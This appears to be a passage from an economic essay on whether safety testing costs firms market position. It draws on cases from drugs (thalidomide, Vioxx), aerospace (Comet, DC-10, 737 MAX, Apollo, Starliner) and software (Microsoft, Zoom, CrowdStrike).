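The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for nausea, and about 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe malformations. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961. In the United States, Richardson-Merrell had applied to sell it in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. The FDA still had not approved the drug when the news arrived from Germany.

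This case passes the first check, because Kelsey's repeated requests show that safety review caused the delay. Merrell lost more than a year of American sales, but no rival used the time to take its place, and the company avoided being responsible for injuries that could have affected thousands of American children. Few delays bring such a large benefit, which is also why people remember this one.

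Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962. Under the previous law, a company had to show that its drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object within a set time. After 1962 it had to wait for the FDA's approval and prove, in well-controlled trials, that the drug worked.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the law had cost patients. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to it. The law also saved patients money they would have wasted on useless drugs, but he thought this benefit was small. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their spending on medicines.

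Critics replied that much of the fall had other causes. The number of new drugs had begun to drop before 1962 and also dropped in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted such strict rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen threefold without the law, as Britain's did, then the law halved it, and other causes account for more than half of the decline.

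Peltzman may also have undercounted the useless drugs. When the FDA reviewed the products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, it judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 ineffective. Many of these were combinations of older ingredients, which Peltzman did not count as new drugs, so the review weakens his estimate but does not overturn it. FDA officials argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed, and that most of the missing drugs would have added little.

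In 1973 William Wardell, a pharmacologist, showed that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a delay known as the "drug lag". Beta blockers, which treat heart disease, were among the late drugs, and critics argued that Americans had died because of the delay. But practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain but never approved by the FDA, turned out to damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s.

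Neither Peltzman's estimate nor the drug lag shows that careful companies lost market position to careless ones. British and American companies both needed FDA approval to sell in the United States, and both could launch in Britain first. The FDA's requirement depended on where a company sold its drug, so moving its laboratories abroad would not have exempted it.

### Why a common rule costs less position

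A rule that delays every entrant equally does not change the gaps between their launches. If one company would have launched in January and its rival in June, requiring an extra year of trials from both moves their launches to January and June of the following year. The safety-data requirement for Covid-19 vaccines affected Pfizer and Moderna in much the same way.

In the single-prize formula, a company that stops alone for a time d keeps exp(−(b + r)d) of the value of its race, where b is the rivals' discovery rate and r is the discount rate. If a rule stops everyone, the company keeps exp(−rd), because no rival can win during the delay. The losses below assume a discount rate of 10% and a one-year delay.

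| Rivals' average time to succeed | Loss if one company stops alone | Loss if a rule stops everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| 2 years | 45% | 10% |
| 6 months | 88% | 10% |

A rule that applies to every company prevents more of a careful company's loss when its rivals are faster. The remaining 10% is still a real loss, and it can be larger for drugs, because a patent usually starts well before approval and a longer trial shortens the period of protected sales. Since 1984, US law has given companies some of that time back.

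In practice, rules seldom delay every company equally. A required trial may cost $100 million whether the drug goes on to earn $150 million or $5 billion, so companies with small markets or little cash drop out or sell their drugs to larger ones. Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had greatly reduced the research productivity of smaller drug companies. Larger companies lost less, and gained sales because they faced less competition. Companies that already sold a product when the 1962 law came in also had an advantage, because they could usually keep selling it while the FDA spent years reviewing its effectiveness, whereas a challenger had to prove that its drug worked before selling it.

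Rules can also favour followers. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later ones. Stern estimated that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, perhaps because they could least afford the wait.

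Technical novelty explained little of the extra time pioneers spent in review. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA published clear guidelines on the evidence required for a type of device, so pioneers seem to wait partly because nobody has yet settled which tests are needed. A regulator that decides on the tests early could reduce the follower's advantage without making them easier. For drugs, however, earlier research found that early entrants got through review faster, so Stern's result may not apply to other products.

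### Approval against the clock

Speeding up a regulator has its own risks. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to finish reviews by fixed deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and about four times the odds of getting a serious new warning.

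Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Difficult cases may also be more likely to run up to the deadline. But a larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among these drugs.

Suppose a company's drug will sell $1 billion a year and a withdrawal would cost the company $5 billion. One more month of review costs up to $83 million in sales, so it pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a withdrawal by about 1.7 percentage points. Companies withdraw only a few percent of new drugs for safety reasons, so the extra month would have to remove a large part of the risk. That seems too much to expect for a typical drug, but it may be realistic for one with an unexplained warning sign in its trials.

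### Vioxx and Celebrex

Merck's painkiller Vioxx belonged to a new class of drugs, the COX-2 inhibitors, designed to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs. Searle's Celebrex, a drug in the same class that Pfizer helped to sell, won FDA approval on the last day of 1998. Vioxx followed in May 1999. Both drugs soon sold more than $2 billion a year, so winning approval five months later did Merck little harm.

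Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, with about 8,000 patients, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The results reached Merck in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but several times as many heart attacks. The published paper reported heart attack rates of 0.4% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen. It left out three further heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and the journal later criticised its authors for the omission. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. VIGOR alone could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

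Merck continued to sell Vioxx, and in 2002 the FDA had the company add information about the heart risk to the label. A trial called APPROVe, which Merck had set up to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, later confirmed the risk. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, and its shares fell 27% that day, a loss of about $27 billion in market value.

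In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx lawsuits from patients and their families. It paid another $950 million in 2011 to settle criminal and civil claims by the US government over its marketing of the drug, and agreed in 2016 to pay shareholders $830 million. These settlements total about $6.6 billion, more than two and a half times the drug's 2003 sales of $2.5 billion.

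Whether caution would have saved Merck money depends on when the company took it. Suppose a heart trial before launch had delayed Vioxx by a year and cost $2.5 billion in sales. To break even, the trial would have had to cut the chance of a $6.6 billion payout by 38 percentage points, and before VIGOR few people would have put the risk that high. After March 2000 the drug was already on sale, so a heart trial would not have delayed its launch. Even a $200 million trial would have paid for itself by cutting the chance of the payout by about three percentage points.

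That leaves out what such a trial would have found. If the trial had ended sales two years sooner, Merck would have lost about $5 billion in revenue and still owed something to patients the drug had already harmed. Merck therefore had a financial reason not to run the trial, and would have had one even without competitors. The balance was very different for society. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

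Vioxx is limited evidence about racing. No safety work delayed the drug, so the case cannot show how a delay affects market position. Vioxx clearly lost its position when a safety fault took its sales from $2.5 billion a year to zero. It is less clear that competition with Celebrex caused Merck's failure to investigate, because the size of the market, as well as the rivalry, gave Merck a reason to play down bad news.

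After Merck withdrew Vioxx, sales of Pfizer's competing drug, Celebrex, fell from $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005. The withdrawal was only part of the reason. In December 2004 a trial of Celebrex at high doses also found extra heart attacks and strokes. In April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw a second COX-2 drug, Bextra, and required a prominent warning on Celebrex. In 2007 the FDA refused to approve Arcoxia, Merck's successor to Vioxx.

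Pfizer's Celebrex survived as the only drug of its kind on the American market. Doctors were suspicious of the whole class for several years, but Celebrex's sales had recovered to nearly $3 billion by 2013. In 2016 a trial of 24,000 patients found that, at moderate doses, it was no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen.

Statins fared much better after a similar scare. When Bayer withdrew its statin, Baycol, in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown, doctors kept prescribing Lipitor and the other statins because the problem was far more common with Baycol. A careful company can benefit from a rival's accident if customers can tell that its product does not have the same fault.

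## Evidence from aerospace

Regulators usually ground a dangerous aircraft until the manufacturer has corrected the fault, whereas the maker of a dangerous drug may withdraw it for good, as Merck did with Vioxx. An aerospace accident therefore often causes a delay, which can be compared with the time the company saved by testing less.

### The Comet and the 707

The British de Havilland Comet carried the first fare-paying jet passengers on May 2, 1952. It was more than 100 miles an hour faster than any propeller airliner, and the magazine Popular Mechanics wrote that Britain was three to five years ahead of the rest of the world in jetliners.

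On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets while de Havilland modified every part it suspected. Flights resumed on March 23, although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate, and airlines did not fly it again until 1958.

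To find the cause, investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight. The fuselage split after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights. Repeated stress had cracked the metal at the corner of an opening, a process called fatigue.

De Havilland had tested the Comet more thoroughly than the rules required, which makes it hard to blame the crashes on haste. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the rules required a test at 1.33 times normal cabin pressure, and de Havilland went up to twice normal pressure. In 1953 it put the same fuselage through 16,000 simulated flights, although the Comet's planned life was only 10,000. But the high-pressure test had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in service had not been through that test,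 and two were lost after far fewer flights, one near Elba after 1,290 and one near Naples after 900.

A test on a new fuselage would have taken little time. The investigators' tank aged the Comet nearly 40 times faster than airline service, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale*. At three hours per flight, the tank could simulate 10,000 flights in about a month. De Havilland could have run the test in the two and a half years between the Comet's first flight and its certification, without delaying the launch. The company did not know that it needed to use a new fuselage for the test, and British rules did not require one until 1956.

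The decision to resume Comet flights in March 1954 is better evidence of impatience, because BOAC's financial losses and concern for national prestige added to the pressure to fly again. The Comet returned to service for only 16 days. But a longer wait might not have revealed the fault, because the decisive tank tests began only after the second crash.

| Aircraft | First airline service | Number built |
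|---|---|---|
| Comet, all versions | May 1952 | 114 |
| Boeing 707 | October 1958 | 855 |
| Douglas DC-8 | September 1959 | 556 |

The crashes explain only part of this gap. Boeing began work on its jet prototype in 1952, before any Comet fuselage had failed from fatigue, and flew it in July 1954. The 707 that followed could carry more than three times as many passengers as the first Comet. It also flew further and cost less to run. BOAC ordered 19 of the improved Comet 4 in 1955, but in 1956 even BOAC agreed to buy 707s.

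Without the crashes, de Havilland could probably have sold more jets before 1958. The American airline Pan Am had already ordered three Comet 3s, a planned longer-range version. The grounding therefore took away most of the company's head start, but the Comet would probably have lost the market after 1958 anyway because of its size and range. A de Havilland executive told TIME in 1954 that the company would have lost four to six months even if investigators had found the cause the next day. That was a small part of its lead, and the company spent most of the four years finding the fault and building a stronger aircraft.

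Boeing and Douglas also gained from coming second, as some second-mover models predict. They used thicker fuselage skins, and Boeing designed the 707's structure to stop cracks from spreading. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, recalled American manufacturers admitting privately that they would have had the same accidents if de Havilland had not had them first. He had a reason to remember it that way, but his account is plausible because few engineers anywhere understood fatigue in pressurised cabins at the time.

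### The DC-10 and the TriStar

McDonnell Douglas left a known fault in its DC-10, and the aircraft still outsold its closest rival after the fault killed 346 people.

The DC-10 and Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar were both large three-engined airliners designed for much the same airlines. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971 and the TriStar in April 1972. Lockheed's delay came from trouble at Rolls-Royce, the TriStar's only engine supplier, and not from safety work. Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in February 1971 because the engine had cost far more to develop than it expected, and the British government had to rescue the company before Lockheed could get its engines.

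The DC-10's cargo door opened outwards, which saved space in the hold but left only the latches to hold the door shut against the cabin pressure. A door blew open during a ground test in 1970, more than a year before the aircraft entered service. McDonnell Douglas changed the design, but in June 1972 a door came off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilots managed to land, and all 67 people on board survived.

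Later that month Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, warned in a memo that doors would open again and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the warning on, partly because they feared having to pay for the changes. The FAA could have ordered airlines to modify the doors, but it let McDonnell Douglas ask them to instead. On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its door near Paris and crashed, killing everyone on board. The factory had recorded all the changes to that door as complete, but workers had left out an essential part.

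McDonnell Douglas built 386 DC-10 airliners and 60 tankers for the US Air Force. Lockheed built 250 TriStars, half the number it needed to break even, and then stopped making airliners.

The DC-10 case is evidence that companies do not always lose market position when they rush. Most of the harm from the Paris crash fell on the victims and their families. The FAA ordered changes to the door afterward but did not ground the fleet, so McDonnell Douglas lost little time. Airlines that already flew the DC-10 had trained their crews and bought spare parts for it, and few passengers chose a flight by aircraft type.

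But McDonnell Douglas seems to have gained little by leaving the fault in the DC-10's door. It had more than a year after the ground test to design a better one, and after the Windsor accident it could have made repairs without giving up its lead, because the aircraft was already in service. The DC-10 also had a long-range version by 1972, seven years before the TriStar did, so it would probably have outsold the TriStar even with a safe door.

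The DC-10's reputation suffered in 1979, when one lost an engine in Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for about five weeks. Investigators traced the accident to damage during maintenance, not to the cargo door. Sales were weak afterwards, but airlines were also facing a recession and had new twin-engined aircraft to choose from.

### The 737 MAX and the A320neo

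Competition influenced the Boeing 737 MAX from the start. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing changed its plans within a few months. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that Boeing would probably design a new aircraft for the end of the decade instead of putting new engines on the 737.

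That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, called Boeing to say the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July American announced an order for 260 Airbus jets, but it also promised to buy 100 737s with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet formally launched. One analyst estimated that developing this version would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. By the end of August Boeing had commitments for 496 of the re-engined 737s, which it named the MAX. When the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for it.

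Boeing probably protected its market position by choosing new engines over a new aircraft. Narrower design decisions made the MAX dangerous. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly. One Boeing engineer questioned the reliance on one sensor in 2015, and others warned about faulty readings and repeated activation.

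Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which would make it cheap for them to stay with Boeing. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so most pilots did not know the software existed.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing began work on a software fix while airlines kept flying the MAX. That December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The FAA let it fly again in November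 2020, after 20 months, and China kept it grounded longer.

By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX crashes at almost $19 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's had estimated that the company made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the cost equaled the profit on at least 1,250 aircraft.

A small reduction in risk would therefore have covered the cost of more safety work. Boeing delivered 256 MAXs in 2018, or about 21 a month. If redesigning MCAS had delayed the launch by a month and Boeing had lost those 21 sales entirely, it would have given up about $320 million in profit. The redesign would have made up for that loss if it cut the chance of a $19 billion disaster by 1.7 percentage points. The delay would probably have cost Boeing less than $320 million, because most customers would have waited a month for their aircraft.

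Simulator training is a harder case. Southwest's first order was for 150 MAXs, so the discount would have come to $150 million, but Boeing would also have lost one of its main arguments for choosing the MAX over the A320neo. Nobody outside Boeing knows how many orders it would have lost as a result. Even if Boeing had lost the profit on 100 aircraft, up to $1.5 billion, training would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the disaster by about nine percentage points. A reduction that large would have been a lot to expect before the first crash, but much less so after it.

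#### Deliveries and backlogs

Deliveries show how much position Boeing lost.

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2022 | 480 | 661 | 42% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |
| 2026, to the end of November | 569 | 709 | 45% |

The 2026 figures come from *Boeing liefert im November 45 Flugzeuge aus* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Airbus Needs About 161 December Deliveries to Meet 2026 Goal* (2026).

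The grounding clearly caused the fall in 2019, but later years are harder to interpret. The pandemic reduced demand from 2020, and manufacturing faults delayed deliveries of Boeing's larger 787. In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts securing it. The FAA then limited MAX production, and a strike stopped production for several weeks that autumn.

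Boeing's share of the two companies' combined backlog, the aircraft that customers have ordered but not yet received, changed much less. At the end of 2018 Boeing had a backlog of about 5,900 aircraft and Airbus about 7,600, which gave Boeing 44% of the total. At the end of 2025 Boeing had more than 6,100 and Airbus about 8,750, which gave Boeing 41%. Boeing's share of the backlog had therefore fallen by about three percentage points, although its share of deliveries had at one point fallen by 28.

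One reason is that Airbus could not use most of the time Boeing lost. In 2019 Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft than the year before, but Airbus delivered only 63 more, because its factories were already nearly full. An airline that left Boeing would have had to join the back of the Airbus queue. Airbus was aiming for 870 deliveries in 2026, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026), and at that rate its backlog would take about ten years to clear. Customers still cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but many of them had also lost most of their passengers to the pandemic.

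Airlines have since returned to the MAX. Boeing won 165 orders in October 2026, its best October since 1997, and 150 of them were for the MAX, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026). The same queues would have protected Boeing if it had launched the MAX a few months later, because customers who waited through a 20-month grounding would probably have waited for a redesigned MCAS.

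### Apollo and the race to the Moon

The prize in the race to the Moon was prestige, and almost all of it would go to the country that landed first. On January 27, 1967, a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of the spacecraft for the first crewed Apollo flight. The cabin held pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch in time. NASA redesigned the hatch, removed much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin at launch. The first crewed flight, due in February 1967, took place in October 1968.

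The first crewed flight was 20 months late, but the landing cannot have been delayed by that much. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Twenty months earlier, in November 1967, the Saturn V rocket was only making its first test flight, without a crew. The lunar lander was not ready for astronauts to test in space until March 1969. Much of the work on the spacecraft therefore took place while NASA was still waiting for the rocket or the lander.

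The Soviet Union could not use the time either. Its new Soyuz spacecraft crashed in April 1967, killing the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov, and the next crewed Soyuz flew 18 months later. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed twice in 1969 before Apollo 11 landed. To save time and money, the N1's developers had not built a stand for test-firing the complete 30-engine first stage. All four N1 launches failed while that stage was firing, and the Soviet Union then abandoned the rocket.

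NASA's lead was smaller in the race to send people around the Moon without landing. In September 1968, a Soviet spacecraft carried tortoises around the Moon and brought them back alive. NASA sent the crew of Apollo 8 into lunar orbit that December, partly because it feared that cosmonauts would get there first. If the Soviet spacecraft had been reliable enough to carry people a few months earlier, NASA might have lost that race because of the time it spent on repairs after the fire.

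Safety work delayed Apollo's crewed flights, so the case passes the first check. The United States still landed people on the Moon first, because the Soviet programme had started late, divided its money among rival designers and never had a working Moon rocket. A leader facing a stronger rival could not count on the same result.

### Starliner and Crew Dragon

In 2014 NASA hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing received a contract worth up to $4.2 billion for its Starliner spacecraft, and SpaceX received one worth up to $2.6 billion for Crew Dragon. Both hoped to fly a crew by 2017. SpaceX first flew one in May 2020, and Boeing in June 2024.

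Boeing lost much of this time after an uncrewed test flight in December 2019. Starliner's clock was wrong by 11 hours, so the spacecraft burned too much fuel and could not reach the station. Boeing had tested the software in sections but never simulated the whole flight from launch to docking, which would have taken just over a day. It set aside $410 million to repeat the flight, and succeeded only in May 2022, 29 months after the first attempt. A complete simulation would not have prevented the whole delay, because corroded valves caused nine months of it.

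SpaceX had a serious failure too, in April 2019, when one of its capsules exploded during a ground test of the engines that would carry astronauts away from a failing rocket. The test exposed a faulty valve design with nobody on board. Engineers replaced the valve, and SpaceX flew its first crew 13 months after the explosion. But SpaceX also had an advantage unrelated to its safety work, because it had been flying cargo to the space station in an earlier Dragon since 2012.

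On Starliner's first crewed flight, several thrusters malfunctioned and helium leaked. Boeing argued that the spacecraft could bring its two astronauts home, but NASA decided to return it empty. It landed safely in September 2024, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX Dragon in March 2025. NASA later classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, as Adkison (2026) reports in *NASA and Boeing are moving forward with a Starliner launch*.

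According to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026), NASA's investigation produced 61 recommendations. Boeing has altered the spacecraft to keep its thrusters cooler and will change their valves. The next flight will carry no crew. By late October, NASA had scheduled it for January 2027 (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026).

NASA bought more flights from SpaceX, which by September 2026 was preparing Crew-13, its thirteenth regular crew mission to the station, while Boeing had not flown any. Boeing is still in the market because NASA wants two suppliers in case one has to stop flying. That same month, NASA announced plans to take up its options for a fifth and sixth Starliner flight. A buyer with this policy may keep a company in the market even when the company is years late.

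### What groundings and certification change

The risk of a grounding gives a company a reason to test more even if it cares only about speed. If extra testing takes one month and a grounding would last 20 months, the testing saves time on average when it cuts the chance of a grounding by more than five percentage points. The same calculation gives very different results for the other delays.

| Accident or failure | Time lost afterwards | Fall in probability needed to justify one month of testing |
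|---|---|---|
| Comet crashes, 1954 | 54 months | 1.9 percentage points |
| Starliner test flight, 2019 | 29 months | 3.4 points |
| Apollo fire, 1967 | 20 months | 5 points |
| 737 MAX crashes | 20 months | 5 points |
| DC-10 crash near Paris, 1974 | No grounding | No fall would be enough |

The calculation treats a month on the ground as no worse than a month's delay before launch. For airliners it is often much worse, because the manufacturer has to compensate airlines and store the aircraft it cannot deliver. But these are all cases in which something went badly wrong, and a company deciding whether to test does not know how long a grounding would last. The DC-10 shows that a manufacturer's incentive to be cautious also depends heavily on the regulator. When the FAA did not ground the fleet, McDonnell Douglas's only reasons for caution were the risk of lawsuits, its reputation and its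 conscience.

Certification removes some of the competitive pressure to skip tests, because Boeing and Airbus must both satisfy regulators before they can sell an aircraft. Competition still affects the choices that the rules leave open, such as how many sensors a piece of software uses, and it affects which rules apply. The FAA certified the MAX as a new version of a 1967 design and let Boeing keep an older fault-warning system that it could not have used in a completely new aircraft. Airbus likewise adapted an older aircraft to make the A320neo. If safety rules are stricter for new designs than for modified ones, a company in a hurry has a reason to keep modifying an old design.

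## Evidence from software and driverless cars

It can make sense for most software companies to release a product early and fix it later, because they can send out a correction overnight and few of them need a regulator's permission to sell. By contrast, airlines could not fly the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing corrected its software.

### Sell first, fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing bugs afterwards. A fix, or patch, costs about the same to write whether a thousand people install it or a million. A firm with more customers therefore has more reason to release early, with more bugs, and patch them later. The maker of a physical product has to repair every unit, so a larger market doesn't give it the same reason to release early.

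Suppose launching a month early is worth $1 per customer but leaves a fault in the product. A software firm can patch the fault for $2 million in total, while a manufacturer would have to spend $2 on each unit.

| Customers | Gain from launching a month early | Cost of patching the software | Cost of repairing the physical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
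| 10 million | $10 million | $2 million | $20 million |

The manufacturer should wait in both cases, but the software firm should launch early if it has 10 million customers.

Early release can also benefit customers, who get to use the product sooner. In the model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. In a 2003 version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang added a second firm. The firm with the more valuable product then releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but also spends more on patches.

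August and Niculescu (2013) give more reasons to release software early. An early release has longer to sell before it goes out of date, and its users report errors that the firm would otherwise have to pay testers to find. Many programs also attract users because other people already use them.

*Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) models cloud software, which runs on the vendor's computers instead of the customer's. In the model, a cloud vendor bears a larger share of the cost of defects than a vendor whose software runs on customers' computers. Even so, the cloud vendor earns most by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them.

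Patching software later works badly if the harm comes before the patch or can't be undone, or if customers don't install the patch. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers running Microsoft's database software, most of them within ten minutes, although Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier. The worm slowed the internet for many people who had never bought the software, and Microsoft did not have to compensate them.

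Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements of security flaws and found that the vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on average, a loss of about $860 million in market value. The fall was larger if the flaw was severe, if the vendor had no patch ready, and if the vendor was small or had more competitors. Competition can therefore increase the penalty for a flaw as well as the reward for speed. Arora, Forman and colleagues found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010) that patching times depended on how many rivals had the same flaw, so competition also seems to make vendors repair flaws sooner.

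The 0.6% figure cannot apply to every flaw. Microsoft issued 60 security bulletins in 2001 (Thurrott, 2002, *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*), and a 0.6% fall for each would have cut the company's value by about 30% that year. Telang and Wattal studied flaws that had attracted public attention, and investors probably expect most of the others.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through Microsoft's server software, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. The Windows division stopped writing new code the following month so its staff could take security training and search the existing code for flaws.

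Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that the halt would last for February, but it lasted longer. Gates told customers that more than 8,500 engineers had stopped for two months, according to *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, while Thurrott put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that Microsoft had spent more than $100 million on security in six months, mostly because of the halt. A Microsoft executive later put the cost at $200 million, according to Datamation's *Microsoft promises a more secure 2003*.

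The halt delayed the next version of Windows for servers, which was already late. Microsoft had first hoped to release it by the end of 2001, and then in the first half of 2002. In March 2002 it moved the date to the second half of the year, partly because of the security work (Galli 2002, *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again*). According to eWeek, the product came out as Windows Server 2003 in April 2003, almost ten months after the end of June 2002, Microsoft's deadline before the March change.

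A halt of 10 to 12 weeks accounts for less than a third of those ten months. Cherry (2002) suspected in *Windows .NET Server Delayed* that other development problems were partly to blame. Microsoft also added a final security review in late 2002, which may have taken more time. The case only partly passes the first check, because safety work caused some of the delay but probably not all of it.

Microsoft could also have avoided some of the delay by starting the security work sooner. Lipner and Howard (2005), who both worked on security at Microsoft, explain in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the company squeezed this work into a short period when it should have spread it over the whole project. They say this had a significant effect on schedules. For later products, engineers began to look for likely attacks while designing the software, and used automated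 tools to check the code as they wrote it.

Microsoft gained market share in the year of the halt. Windows rose from 50.5% of new server licences in 2001 to 55.1% in 2002, while Linux rose from 22.4% to 23.1% (Foley, *Windows And Linux Gain Ground*, 2003). These figures understate the use of Linux because they count only paid licences (The Register, *Windows, Linux gain in server sales, but what about 'free'?*, 2003).

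By late 2003, revenue from servers sold with Linux was growing by 50% a year, compared with 10% for Windows, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC Windows Server Sales Booming Linux Growing Faster* (2003). Windows servers still brought in more than four times as much revenue. Some customers may have chosen Linux because Microsoft was late, but Linux was also cheaper and improving quickly.

Microsoft probably lost little because it could keep selling Windows 2000 Server while customers waited. In return it got a much safer product. Microsoft counted nine critical or important security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first 320 days on sale, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. Even at $200 million, the halt cost less than 1% of the company's revenue that year.

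### Zoom freezes its features

Zoom stopped adding ordinary features when it had the most new customers to win. Daily participants in its video meetings rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, as Covid-19 kept people at home. Strangers broke into meetings, and researchers found that Zoom had exaggerated how well it encrypted calls. On April 1, the company froze all features unrelated to privacy, safety or security for 90 days. By July 1, it had released more than 100 features in those three areas (Zoom, 2020).

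Zoom's rivals kept competing during this time. By the end of April, Microsoft Teams had 75 million daily users and Google Meet had more than 100 million daily participants, according to ITPro's *Zoom quietly corrects misleading claims of over 300 million daily users*. Zoom had 300 million daily participants, a measure that counts a person again for each meeting they join. In June, both rivals added features to match or overtake Zoom, but Pressman (2020), in *Microsoft Teams, Google Meet add more features to catch up to Zoom*, still called Zoom the top app on the market.

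| Quarter ending | Zoom's revenue | Customers with more than ten employees |
|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2020 | $328.2 million | 265,400 |
| July 31, 2020 | $663.5 million | 370,200 |

These figures come from Zoom's first- and second-quarter results. Revenue doubled in a quarter that was mostly under the freeze, so the freeze didn't drive customers away in large numbers. It is harder to say whether Zoom would have grown faster without the freeze, because the pandemic was creating demand for all such products.

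The security work also won back some customers. New York City's schools, with about 1.1 million pupils, stopped using Zoom in early April because of its security problems and allowed it again in May after the company made changes. Zoom stayed on sale during the 90 days of security work, so the company lost only the other improvements it might have made in that time, whereas a company that holds back a whole product has no sales from it.

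### CrowdStrike's customers stay

On July 19, 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart, so staff had to repair them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost a total of $5.4 billion.

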